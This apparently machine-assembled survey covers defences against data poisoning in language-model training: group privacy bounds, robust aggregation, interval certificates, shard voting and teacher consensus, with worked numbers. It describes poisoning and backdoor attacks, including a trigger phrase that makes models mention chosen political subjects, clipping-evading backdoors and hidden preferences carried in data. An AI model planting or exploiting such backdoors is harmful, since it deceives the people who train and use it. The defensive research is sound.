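Google trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD from the start of pretraining. This protects the pretraining data too, but it makes the model considerably less capable, and the guarantee still only limits the influence of each individual sequence. VaultGemma also uses the same tokenizer as earlier Gemma models. Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy, so the guarantee doesn't cover the data used to build it.

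## Limiting a group of poisoned samples in a single model

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, but an attacker who can publish one web page can usually publish many. When everyone's data train the same parameters, a developer has three ways to limit the combined effect of the poisoned samples: extend the privacy guarantee to several samples, compare contributors' updates and discount the unusual ones, or calculate every model that the altered data could have produced.

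### The privacy guarantee for k samples

Suppose an attacker adds k samples and wants training to have a particular outcome, such as a model with a working backdoor. Adding the samples one at a time gives a chain of datasets, each a neighbour of the one before. Write p₀ for the probability of the outcome on the original data and p_k for its probability after k additions. Differential privacy limits every step:

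p₁ ≤ e^ε·p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε·p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε)·p₀ + (1 + e^ε)·δ

After k steps,

p_k ≤ e^(kε)·p₀ + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))·δ.

The brackets contain k terms and the last is the largest, so the group has a guarantee of (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ). The table shows this guarantee for VaultGemma's ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Poisoned sequences | Permitted factor, e^(kε) | Additive term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
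| 3 | 403 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.00013 |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | 0.59 |
| 12 | 26 billion | 4.7 |

With three sequences, an outcome that had a probability of 0.01% could reach about 4%. With twelve, the additive term exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing. (Adding the bracketed terms exactly, instead of rounding each up to the largest, delays this by one sequence.) Even for an outcome as rare as one in a million, the bound already fails at seven sequences.

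In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made models write gibberish. Those documents would fill about 410 such sequences. To keep the combined permitted factor for all of them below 2.7, each sequence would need an ε of about 0.0024.

This derivation works for any differentially private procedure, so it doesn't use the details of DP-SGD. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, calculates the group's guarantee directly. Because DP-SGD selects samples independently, the number of the group's k samples in a batch follows a binomial distribution. If a batch contains j of them, they can move the sum of clipped gradients by at most jC. The calculation compares noise centred on zero with noise centred on jC for a random j, then combines the evidence from all the steps numerically. The result is exact for the worst case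 if the observer sees the model after every step.

In a test with 2,000 steps and a 1% chance of selection, ε grew almost in proportion to k, even after reaching about 50, while the general formula gave values that grew exponentially. To prove a given δ for a group, the general formula needs a far smaller δ for a single sample, and at σ = 1 a widely used library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) provides a similar direct calculation for attackers who insert some records and remove others.

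Better accounting has limited benefit at VaultGemma's settings. Even if ε grew only in exact proportion to k, it would be 24 for twelve sequences, which still allows an outcome's probability to change by a factor of 26 billion.

### Poisoning attacks on private training

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a limit on what poisoning can achieve. They describe the attacker's goal as a cost to reduce, such as the model's average loss on the answers the attacker wants. If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, altering k samples can't reduce its expected value J by more than a fixed factor:

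J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

An attacker therefore needs at least ln(τ)/ε poisoned samples to divide the cost by τ. A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 samples at ε = 0.1, but might take only two at ε = 2. The protection is weaker when δ is above zero, because a finite number of samples might then reduce the cost to zero.

Ma and colleagues also attacked small private models. Their attacker knew the whole training set and the learning method, but not the random noise, and used gradient descent to adjust the chosen samples. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, at ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the model towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. In another test, at ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine samples raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The formula offered no protection in that test because it permits a reduction by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

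The attacks grew stronger with more samples or a larger ε, but they always achieved less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it does not account for the particular learning method, or that their attacks may have been too weak.

Clipping explains some of the extra protection. In the ten-point fit with gradients clipped at 10 and no noise, one altered sample barely moves w. If the attacker controls the samples with the largest x, two can move w by 0.10, three by 0.22, four by 0.71 and five by 10. As w moves away from 2, the gradients of the honest samples grow and push it back, until they are clipped too. Six poisoned samples can outweigh the four honest ones at any distance, so w never settles. Without noise this procedure has no finite ε, but it still keeps the effect of two or three bad samples small.

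*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in neural networks. Poisoned samples tended to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. The difference in length was larger when retraining a finished model, because the model already fitted the clean data and the clean samples' gradients had shrunk. DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned sample, even at settings with no meaningful privacy guarantee. Targeted attacks that used several poisoned samples needed more of them to succeed. DP-SGD did little against one strong attack that Hong and colleagues consider unrealistic.

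Researchers disagree about which part of DP-SGD protects against poisoning. *Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, cites Hong and colleagues for the view that noise is the key factor. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) summarises Jagielski and Oprea's reply that differential privacy itself is no defence against poisoning and that the robustness may come from settings other than the noise. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) supports the second view. With clipping but no noise, its basic backdoor had so little effect that an audit could show only that ε was at least 0.11, although the true value is infinite. Common attacks work by giving poisoned samples a large loss, and clipping removes most of that advantage.

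These results depend on the attacker not adapting. In the same audit, a backdoor designed to survive clipping worked better, and *Witches' Brew* found that an attacker who knows the noise level can partly compensate for it. The second test clipped the whole batch's gradient rather than each sample's, so it is weaker evidence about DP-SGD itself.

Noise can also be added to the data, as in *DP-InstaHide* (2021), which blends training images with one another and then adds random noise. Its privacy theory predicted fairly accurately how often an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 would succeed, and the strongest combination of blending and noise stopped the attack completely. A formal guarantee can therefore be a useful guide to practical protection, at least for this kind of attack.

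### Comparing contributors' updates

Clipping limits each gradient separately, so many small contributions in the same direction still add up. Robust aggregation compares the contributions and gives less weight to those that differ from the rest. Most research on it is about federated learning, in which contributors such as hospitals or phones keep their own data, compute an update to a shared model and send only the update to a server. The unit of protection is then the contributor rather than the sample, so a hospital with a million records counts as one unit.

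The server normally averages the updates. With n contributors, an attacker who wants the average to equal U can send nU minus the sum of the other updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no weighted sum tolerates even one such attacker if every contributor has some weight. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way.

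A median or a trimmed mean avoids this. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For a model with many parameters, the server applies the rule to each parameter separately. Both rules work only if most contributors are honest, and the trimmed mean also requires an estimate of the number of attackers, as *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) notes.

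Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. To tolerate f attackers among n contributors, it gives each update Vᵢ the score

s(i) = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ,

and uses the update with the lowest score. A simpler rule would measure the distance to every other update, but two attackers could defeat it. One would send a remote update that drags the average away, and the other would send the new average, which by definition has the smallest total squared distance. Ignoring the furthest updates prevents this. Krum's proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so it takes five contributors to tolerate one attacker and seven to tolerate two.

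Suppose four honest contributors send updates of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for one parameter, which average 1.075. A fifth contributor is an attacker who wants a lower value. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the attacker sends −20, the update 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, in this case three.

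| Rule | Result if the attacker sends −20 | Result if the attacker sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.14 | 1.02 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.97 | 0.87 |

All four robust rules work well against the crude attack. The second attacker copies the lowest honest update, 0.8. Krum gives each of the two identical values a score of 0.04, just below the 0.05 for 1.0, so it picks 0.8, which is about a quarter below the honest average. But the copy barely affects the ordinary mean. The median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the attacker sends.

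Multi-Krum often works better than Krum in practice, but for years it lacked a proof. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analysed an adapted version that tolerates any minority of attackers, such as two out of five. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first proof for Multi-Krum itself. They measure how accurately a rule estimates the honest average when attackers are present, and their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum.

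### Attacks within the honest spread

Robust aggregation can't reject an update that looks honest, so its guarantees depend on how much the honest updates vary. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires the true gradient g to satisfy

‖g‖ > η(n, f) · s,

where s is the typical distance between an honest update and g. The factor η(n, f), which has nothing to do with the learning rate, is about 4.24 for five contributors and one attacker. In the example, the honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.25. If that is the true spread and the true gradient is 1.075, the right-hand side is 1.06 and the condition only just holds. The proof then promises little more than that Krum's average step goes in the right direction.

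The condition gets harder to meet as training proceeds, because gradients shrink near a good solution while the random variation between contributors remains. If each of the model's d parameters varies by a similar amount, the distance s grows with the square root of d, so an attacker can make a small, ordinary-looking change to every parameter and still move the whole update a long way. This bias can accumulate over thousands of rounds. Larger batches help by making the honest updates more alike, and quadrupling each contributor's batch halves the spread.

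These calculations assume that honest contributors draw their data from the same source. Suppose instead that three hospitals treat adults and send updates of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, while two treat children and send 5.0 and 5.2, and none of them is an attacker. The mean is 2.62, but the median is 1.1 and Krum selects 1.0, so under either of these rules the children's hospitals have almost no influence on the model. A server that sees only the updates can't distinguish unusual patients from poisoned data. If it accepts more variation to include the children's hospitals, it also allows an attacker to influence the model more.

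Robust aggregation protects integrity but not privacy. Krum passes on one contributor's update unchanged, which could reveal more about that contributor's data than an average would. The limit on attackers also assumes that each contributor is a separate party. If there were five accounts and one person held three of them, that person would be a majority. Krum is also harder to use on individual samples because it compares every pair of updates. This takes little computation for five hospitals, but one of VaultGemma's batches would require about 134 billion comparisons.

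### Calculating every reachable model

Robust aggregation limits the error in each update but doesn't show whether the poisoned samples could change a particular answer. To check this, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range that contains every parameter value the altered data could produce. If every model in the range gives the same answer to an input, that answer has a certified radius.

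The basic version stores a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. Both start at the parameter's initial value. At each training step:

1. The program runs every sample through the network with these intervals in place of single numbers.
2. It works backwards from the loss to find an interval for each sample's gradient.
3. It combines these into limits g_min and g_max on the batch's average gradient, allowing for up to n altered samples.
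4. It updates the parameter's limits by the rule

w_max ← w_max − η·g_min and w_min ← w_min − η·g_max.

The third step depends on the kind of change. If the change removes samples, the program leaves out the n samples that would affect the average most. If it replaces samples, the new ones could have gradients of any size, so training must clip every gradient entry to between −κ and κ.

For the ten-point fit with κ = 10, the clipped gradients at w = 0 are −2, −8 and eight values of −10, so the first step normally moves w to 0.09. An attacker who replaces one sample can raise the average gradient as far as −7 by turning a −10 into +10, or lower it as far as −9.8 by turning the −2 into −10. After one step, w therefore lies between 0.07 and 0.098. This interval is exact because an actual replacement can reach either limit.

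The computed range is less precise at later steps. Suppose that w lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and that nobody alters any further samples. A high w has a positive gradient and a low w has a negative one, so real training would bring both ends closer to 2, giving a range from 1.94 to 2.06. The interval rule instead combines the highest w with the lowest gradient, although no single model has both, and gives a wider range than before, from 1.86 to 2.14.

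Networks with many parameters add further errors, because the program finds the worst n samples for each parameter separately, whereas a real attacker has to choose the same n for all of them. The program also allows for n altered samples in every batch. The intervals therefore tend to widen with larger models, higher learning rates and longer training. Larger batches narrow them, because the n altered samples are a smaller share of each batch.

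Sosnin and colleagues measured this loss of precision on a model with ten parameters and 128 training samples, one of which might have the wrong label. The widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7, and the calculation took about two seconds. An optimisation program that represented the whole training run exactly reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. Trying every label change confirmed that each of these tighter limits was exact. A small gap remained when they certified answers, because separate intervals still include combinations of parameter values that no dataset produces.

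All these certificates assume that the initial parameters, the order of the samples and settings such as the learning rate stay the same when the data change. They can fail to certify some safe answers, but under these assumptions they never certify an unsafe one.

### Proofs for decision trees

Decision trees suit this approach better because training them mostly involves counting. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* describes Antidote, a tool that proves that removing up to n samples from the training set would not change an answer. If an attacker added at most n of the samples, one of those reduced sets is the original clean data, so the attacker can't have changed the answer.

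In the paper's example, 13 numbers are labeled black or white, and the best tree splits them at 10. Seven of the nine numbers up to 10 are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. Checking every way to remove up to two samples would mean training 92 trees. Antidote instead calculates that the best split stays the same and that the white share on that side cannot fall below 5/7, so the tree always classifies 5 as white. Antidote only has to follow the branch the input takes, and training involves no long series of updates in which errors can build up.

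On images of the digits 1 and 7, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that one image would keep its label with up to 192 poisoned samples. The proof covers about 10⁴³² possible datasets. But Antidote also uses intervals, so it can fail to prove that a safe answer is safe.

### Deletion requests and private answers

The intervals from Abstract Gradient Training can also help when people ask a developer to delete their data. The developer can use them to check whether removing up to n samples could change any given answer. If none of the answers could change, the system could stay in use until the developer retrains it. The deleted samples still affect the parameters until then, so this isn't unlearning in the usual sense. Sosnin and colleagues obtained their tightest intervals for removal, because the calculation doesn't have to allow for new samples.

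The intervals can also reduce the noise needed for private prediction, which adds noise to a model's answers instead of its training. Without further information, the noise has to hide the possibility that one sample reverses a yes-or-no answer. If the answer would survive any n replacements, the required noise is proportional to

e^(−βn), with β at most ε/6.

At ε = 2 and n = 15, the noise would reverse an answer about 1.3% of the time, compared with 18% for the standard method. The ε applies to a single answer, so repeated queries weaken the protection. In tests on medical images, film reviews and artificial data, private prediction came close to its noise-free accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

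### The size of the certified models

Training with interval calculations usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the models tested so far are small. One network with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted household electricity use, and its error bounds remained informative even when an attacker could slightly alter every sample. For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues trained only the last layers with certificates and kept the earlier layers fixed.

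One of these networks classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. It was first trained without images of one disease, and its final layer was then fine-tuned on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease. The certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 images per batch, a fifth of the new class. The certificate doesn't cover poison in the first round of training. Another test fine-tuned the last few layers of a network that predicts a car's steering angle.

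Classification with many classes is harder, because the intervals for the usual loss function become very loose. To certify a classifier of handwritten digits against changed labels, Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers. The calculation took a few seconds. Training an ensemble of 3,000 models, whose votes provide a different certificate, took about 20 hours, but the ensemble's guarantees were stronger in every comparison.

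## Training on separate shards and taking a vote

The developer divides the training set into shards, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote among the models. However harmful a poisoned sample is, it can affect only the model trained on its shard, and the other models can outvote that one. This method can give stronger guarantees than interval calculations because nobody has to trace the sample's effect through training.

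### Certificates from a majority vote

Levine and Feizi introduced the standard version of this method, Deep Partition Aggregation, in 2020:

1. A hash function, which turns a sample's content into a fixed number, assigns each sample to one of S shards.
2. The program trains S models, one per shard.
3. For each input, every model votes for an answer, and the system returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

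Because the hash depends only on the sample, adding or removing one sample leaves every other sample in the same shard. If the program assigned samples to shards in order instead, one extra sample at the start could move all the others to different shards and change every model.

The certificate follows from counting. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winner and V₂ the number for the runner-up. Adding or removing one sample changes one shard, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. After k changes, the lead is at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the answer can't change if

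V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5. The lead of 10 is enough for k = 4, which requires a lead of 9, but not for k = 5, which requires 11. If four votes switch, the count becomes 11 to 9 and the answer stays the same. If a fifth vote switches, the count is tied at 10 to 10, and the tie rule might choose the other answer. The certified radius is therefore 4.

This proof holds even if a single poisoned sample takes complete control of its model, so it applies to any kind of model and any length of training. It requires that retraining on an unchanged shard produces the same model, which means fixing the random seeds and the order of the samples. An attacker who rewrites an existing sample may also move it to a different shard, which counts as one removal and one addition and can change two votes.

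The radius can't exceed (S − 1)/2, however large the dataset is. Twenty models can tolerate at most nine changes. Certifying an answer against the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would require at least 501 models in complete agreement. Training 501 models on separate shards need not take much more compute than training one on everything, since each sample still trains only one model. But each model learns from about 0.2% of the data, and every answer requires running all 501.

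A developer who knows who contributed each sample could assign shards by hashing the contributor's name instead of the sample. One attacker's 250 documents would then all land in the same shard and change at most one vote. The radius would be a number of contributors rather than samples, but an attacker with many accounts could still reach many shards.

Two later variants get larger radii from similar votes. The simple count assumes that every poisoned sample takes a vote from the winner, which is often too pessimistic. Finite aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, hashes samples into smaller pieces and trains each model on several of them. A poisoned sample reaches several models, but the hash determines which ones, so the certificate can account for how those particular votes could change. Run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a second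 round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. If 20 models split 9, 6 and 5, the lead of 3 gives a radius of only 1 under the simple count. But the five models that chose the third answer may score the first well above the second, and the run-off counts them as votes for the first. The certificate must also allow for an attacker who changes which two answers reach the run-off.

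### Stability and validity in generated text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model produces a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are unchanged. If an attacker can change the second token, all the models continue from a different text and the later certificates no longer apply. To certify a whole passage, the system therefore certifies each token and takes the smallest radius as the radius for the passage.

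Many possible changes to a text are also harmless. A cleaning guide can begin with "You should" or "To sanitise" and be equally safe, but it must not recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate stability from validity. An answer is stable against k changes if they can't alter any of its tokens, and valid if they can't make the model produce something from a chosen set of harmful outputs.

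Targeted Partition Aggregation is a method for calculating how many votes an attacker would need to change to make a particular token win. The attack that changes the fewest votes takes them from the leading token and gives them to the target until the leader is level with the second-place token. It then takes votes from both until they are level with the third, and continues this way until the target is ahead of every other token.

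Suppose 20 models are choosing the next word after "Mix the bleach with". The table shows the smallest change that would alter the answer at all and the smallest that would make "ammonia" win.

| Next word | Original votes | After two changes that make "cold" win | After six changes that make "ammonia" win |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| cold | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| plain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ammonia | 0 | 0 | 6 |

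The answer has no certified stability, because one change produces an 8–8 tie. But five changes can't make "ammonia" win, because it would have only five votes, and bringing the other words down to five each would take six changes. The ordinary certificate makes the answer look much less secure than it is, because the models disagree only about how to say "water".

To check a longer harmful sentence, the system gives the models the prompt and the beginning of that sentence, then calculates how hard it would be to force the next token. This covers only the sentences that the developer lists. An attacker could aim for a paraphrase instead, so validity is easier to use when there is a complete list of possible outputs, such as the commands that an agent can issue.

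Voting on every token is slow because all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. With phrase-level voting, each model writes several tokens by itself and the system counts votes for whole phrases. The same proof applies, with phrases in place of tokens. Long phrases weaken the guarantee because models may express the same meaning in different words, which splits the vote. In tests with five-token phrases, Ghitu and Wicker obtained validity guarantees similar to those for single tokens with roughly a fifth of the computation.

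### Tests on tool calls and preference data

Ghitu and Wicker first tested an agent that chooses a software tool for each request. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about one billion parameters, on each shard. Any valid tool call other than the chosen one counted as a harmful output.

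| | No fine-tuning | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in the last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool chosen | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median certified radius | not applicable | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds |

Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU. Answering took 150 seconds because that GPU ran the models one after another. Running them all at once would bring the time back to about 0.3 seconds, but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers saves time because the models can share the computation in the earlier layers.

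A radius of 249 is the highest that 500 votes can give, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the test requests. An attacker would have to alter about 0.5% of the training data to change one of those answers. The models may agree partly because each learned little from its shard. Five hundred copies of the original model, without further training, would agree on every request and have the maximum radius, but they would choose the right tool only 40% of the time. Training raised this to 67%, so the models did learn from their small shards. A certified answer can still be wrong, and the agent chose the wrong tool for a third of the requests.

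The second test used preference training on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Ghitu and Wicker divided the data into 20 shards and trained three different base models on each. The table shows how often they could certify that the first token of an answer would stay the same after k changes to the data.

| Base model | Voting method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
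| OLMo-1B | Simple vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Simple vote | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Simple vote | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% |

The run-off helped, but stability declined quickly over the length of an answer. Against one altered sample, the certificates covered on average about six tokens with a simple vote and eight with a run-off. Against nine altered samples, even the run-off covered no more than 1.3 tokens, far too few to protect a whole answer.

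Validity lasted longer. Ghitu and Wicker treated the dataset's helpful but unsafe answers as the harmful targets. An attacker who altered one sample couldn't force the harmful text to continue during the first 20 to 25 tokens, on average. With nine altered samples, this protection lasted only 8 or 9 tokens.

They also calculated collective certificates, which consider 100 prompts together and limit how many an attacker can affect, without identifying which ones. The attacker has to choose one set of samples to poison, and the set that works best for one prompt may not work for another. This raised the average harmless length to at least 21 tokens with nine altered samples. These results also need checking, because the published formula excludes the shards that don't yet vote for the harmful token, whereas the proof excludes those that already do. This may be only a misprint, but an implementation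 that followed the formula would greatly underestimate the attacker.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training. The two tests also used different tasks and different numbers of shards (500 in one and 20 in the other), so they don't isolate the effect of the training method.

### An attack beyond the certified limit

A certificate assumes the worst case, so voting may also help against attacks that are too large to certify. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Trump or immigration. They compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models, each trained on a separate shard.

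The vote reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons. The largest drop was for OLMo-1B with Trump as the subject, from 47.0% to 1.9%. For Qwen1.5-4B with immigration as the subject, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Gemma2-2B was less vulnerable to begin with, and its highest rate fell from 13.3% to 1.1%.

The certificate can't explain these results, because spreading 10% poison over 20 shards puts some in every shard. Each model in the vote also trained for only 250 steps on a twentieth of the data, while the single model trained for 5,000 steps. Each therefore trained on far fewer poisoned samples, and that number often determines whether a backdoor works. The comparison doesn't include one shard's model alone, so the benefit could come from the voting, the shorter training or both.

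### The shared pretrained model

All the models in these tests start from the same pretrained parameters, and the certificates effectively treat those parameters as trusted. Ghitu and Wicker state that their preference certificates cover only changes to the preference data. A backdoor from pretraining could appear in every model and make them all vote the same way. Hu and colleagues found that such backdoors can survive several stages of clean training. If OLMo-2 contained one, all 500 models might choose the same harmful tool, and the calculated radius would be the maximum, 249.

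To extend this method to pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain each model on its own shard. Dividing VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens among 500 shards would give each model 26 billion. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 1.3 billion parameters. An ensemble of such small models looks possible, but it would be slow to run and probably much less capable than one large model trained on everything.

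### Adding noise to the vote

A vote without noise protects integrity but not confidentiality. When the models are evenly split, one person's sample may decide the answer, and anyone who sees the answer learns something about that sample. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues addressed this with PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). PATE trains a "teacher" model on each shard, adds random noise to the number of votes for each answer, and returns the answer with the highest noisy count.

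One sample can change only one teacher's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every count hides this change and makes the answer (ε, 0)-differentially private. With two possible answers and ε = 1, the noise would reverse a vote of 15 to 5 about 1.2% of the time and a vote of 11 to 9 about 28% of the time. The more the teachers agree, the less likely the noise or a tampered sample is to change the answer.

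*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) explains that a later version of PATE incurs less privacy loss when the teachers strongly agree and can withhold an answer when they don't.

Because repeated answers weaken this protection, PATE uses the noisy vote to label only a limited set of public inputs and trains a "student" model on them. The student can then answer any number of queries without weakening the protection further, because the private data affects its training only through those labels.

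Generating text directly from a private vote is harder because every token is a separate answer. PMixED, an earlier method, moves the predictions of models trained on separate shards towards those of a public model and then averages them. If the total ε is fixed in advance, a longer text leaves less for each token, and the output gets closer to what the public model would produce alone.

### PAC-private generation

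Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use a different kind of guarantee, called PAC privacy, in which the noise depends on how much the models actually disagree. They started with 2,064 private records and made 128 random subsets, with every record in exactly 64 of them. On each subset they trained a LoRA adapter for GPT-2-small, whose original parameters are public. The system secretly picks one adapter at random and uses it throughout. For each token:

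1. The public model selects the 200 most likely candidates.
2. All 128 adapters vote for one of them.
3. The system measures how much the votes differ, giving more weight to the adapters that its earlier internal results make more likely to be the secret one.
4. It adds noise to the secret adapter's vote in proportion to that disagreement and releases the token with the highest result.

If all 128 adapters choose the same token, that token reveals nothing about which adapter is the secret one, so the system adds no noise. This happened at 83% of positions in a test that always used each adapter's most likely token. The adapters can instead sample their tokens to produce more varied text, and if they use the same random numbers, similar adapters still tend to agree.

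The guarantee limits the mutual information between the secret subset and the released text, which is the average amount that the text tells an observer about the choice of subset. If b is the limit for each token, then after T tokens

mutual information ≤ bT.

Each record has a 50% chance of being in the secret subset. The limit on mutual information also limits how often an attacker can correctly guess whether it is:

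success rate ≤ 1/2 + √(bT/2).

With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, bT is about 0.00023, so the attacker is right at most 51.08% of the time. Measured leakage was about 17% of the formula's limit, probably because the system counts every token toward the leakage total even though most need no noise.

### How PAC privacy differs from differential privacy

Differential privacy holds for any dataset, whatever else the attacker knows. The guarantee here concerns a random choice among 128 known subsets, and it assumes the attacker starts with no information about which one the system chose. An attacker who learned from elsewhere whether ten particular records were in the chosen subset could usually identify it, since each answer rules out about half of the remaining subsets. The attacker would then also know whether every other record was in it.

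PAC privacy also doesn't hide that a record belongs to the full collection of 2,064. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this by forcing the 64 adapters whose subsets contained a chosen record to vote for its secret token. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, an observer couldn't tell whether the record was in the secret subset, but the system released the token about half the time whether it was or not. Half of the adapters always vote for the token, so the noise can still select it. Differential privacy for that record would limit how much more often the token could appear than if the collection didn't contain the record.

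The weaker guarantee lets the system keep much more of what it learned. Fine-tuning on all the private articles without protection raised next-token accuracy from 38.2% to 43.9%. The private system reached 42.4%, or 74% of that improvement. With sampled text, it kept 84%.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their system with PMixED, with both set to the same limit of about 73% on membership inference. Their system kept 98% of its noise-free improvement over the public model at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% at 100 tokens and 3% at a million. The comparison doesn't account for the stronger protection that PMixED's differential privacy provides in other respects. Because the collection was small, it also used at most 32 shards for PMixED, whose original tests used 80.

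The private system took about 30 milliseconds per token, five times as long as one ordinary model. The evidence comes from a single small model and about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. Because the subsets overlap, one malicious record can affect 64 of the 128 votes, which removes the protection against poisoning that separate shards provide.

### Keeping only what several sources teach

A certificate that covers a limited number of corrupted samples offers little protection against a malicious data supplier, who can corrupt every sample in a delivery. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) propose training a separate teacher model on each supplier's data and keeping only the behaviour that the teachers share. The teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, one token at a time, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from those answers.

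Averaging the teachers' predictions would only dilute a supplier's hidden influence. Suppose the base model gives the word "panda" a probability of 5%, one teacher gives it 30% and another still gives it 5%. The average is 17.5%, which preserves half of the increase. Narang and colleagues instead tried two stricter rules:

- The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher gives it.
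- The base-relative rule changes the base model's probability only if all the teachers move it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes.

Both give "panda" 5% here, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The base-relative rule falls back on the base model whenever the teachers disagree, so it also depends on that model being safe.

They tested the method on subliminal learning from number lists. Two datasets each taught a model to end its answers with a joke. Each also carried a hidden preference, one for pandas and the other for eagles. The final student named pandas in 5.2% of answers and eagles in 19.6%, close to the base model's 4.6% and 19.8%. It still added the joke 86% of the time. Pooling the two datasets, or averaging the changes to the teachers' parameters, preserved more of the animal preferences.

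A majority vote could not have certified anything in this test, because with two models the lead is never more than two votes. Unanimity is a stricter rule, and it can work even when most suppliers are bad. In another test, all four teachers learned to classify users' requests, but three also learned from harmful medical advice. The table shows the results of different ways of combining them.

| Method | Requests classified correctly | Harmful medical answers |
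|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.8% | 1 of 80 |
| Training on all the data together | 86.1% | 34 of 80 |
| Averaging the changes to parameters | 87.2% | 29 of 80 |
| Agreement of any three teachers | 87.5% | 36 of 80 |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 86.7% | 2 of 80 |

Requiring unanimity also discards useful behaviour that one source leaves out. When three of four datasets taught the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under the minimum rule, but in 104 when only three teachers had to agree. However, the three-teacher rule also let through the harmful medical advice. A developer therefore has to guess how many sources might share an unwanted behaviour and set the threshold above that number.

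The method has no certificate, and the tests made agreement easier than it might be in practice. In the medical test, all the teachers used the same request-classification examples, and the three harmful teachers had identical data and differed only in their random seeds. Narang and colleagues didn't test suppliers who adapt their data to the rule, and they note that one attacker posing as several suppliers could create false agreement.

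### Deleting a sample from one shard

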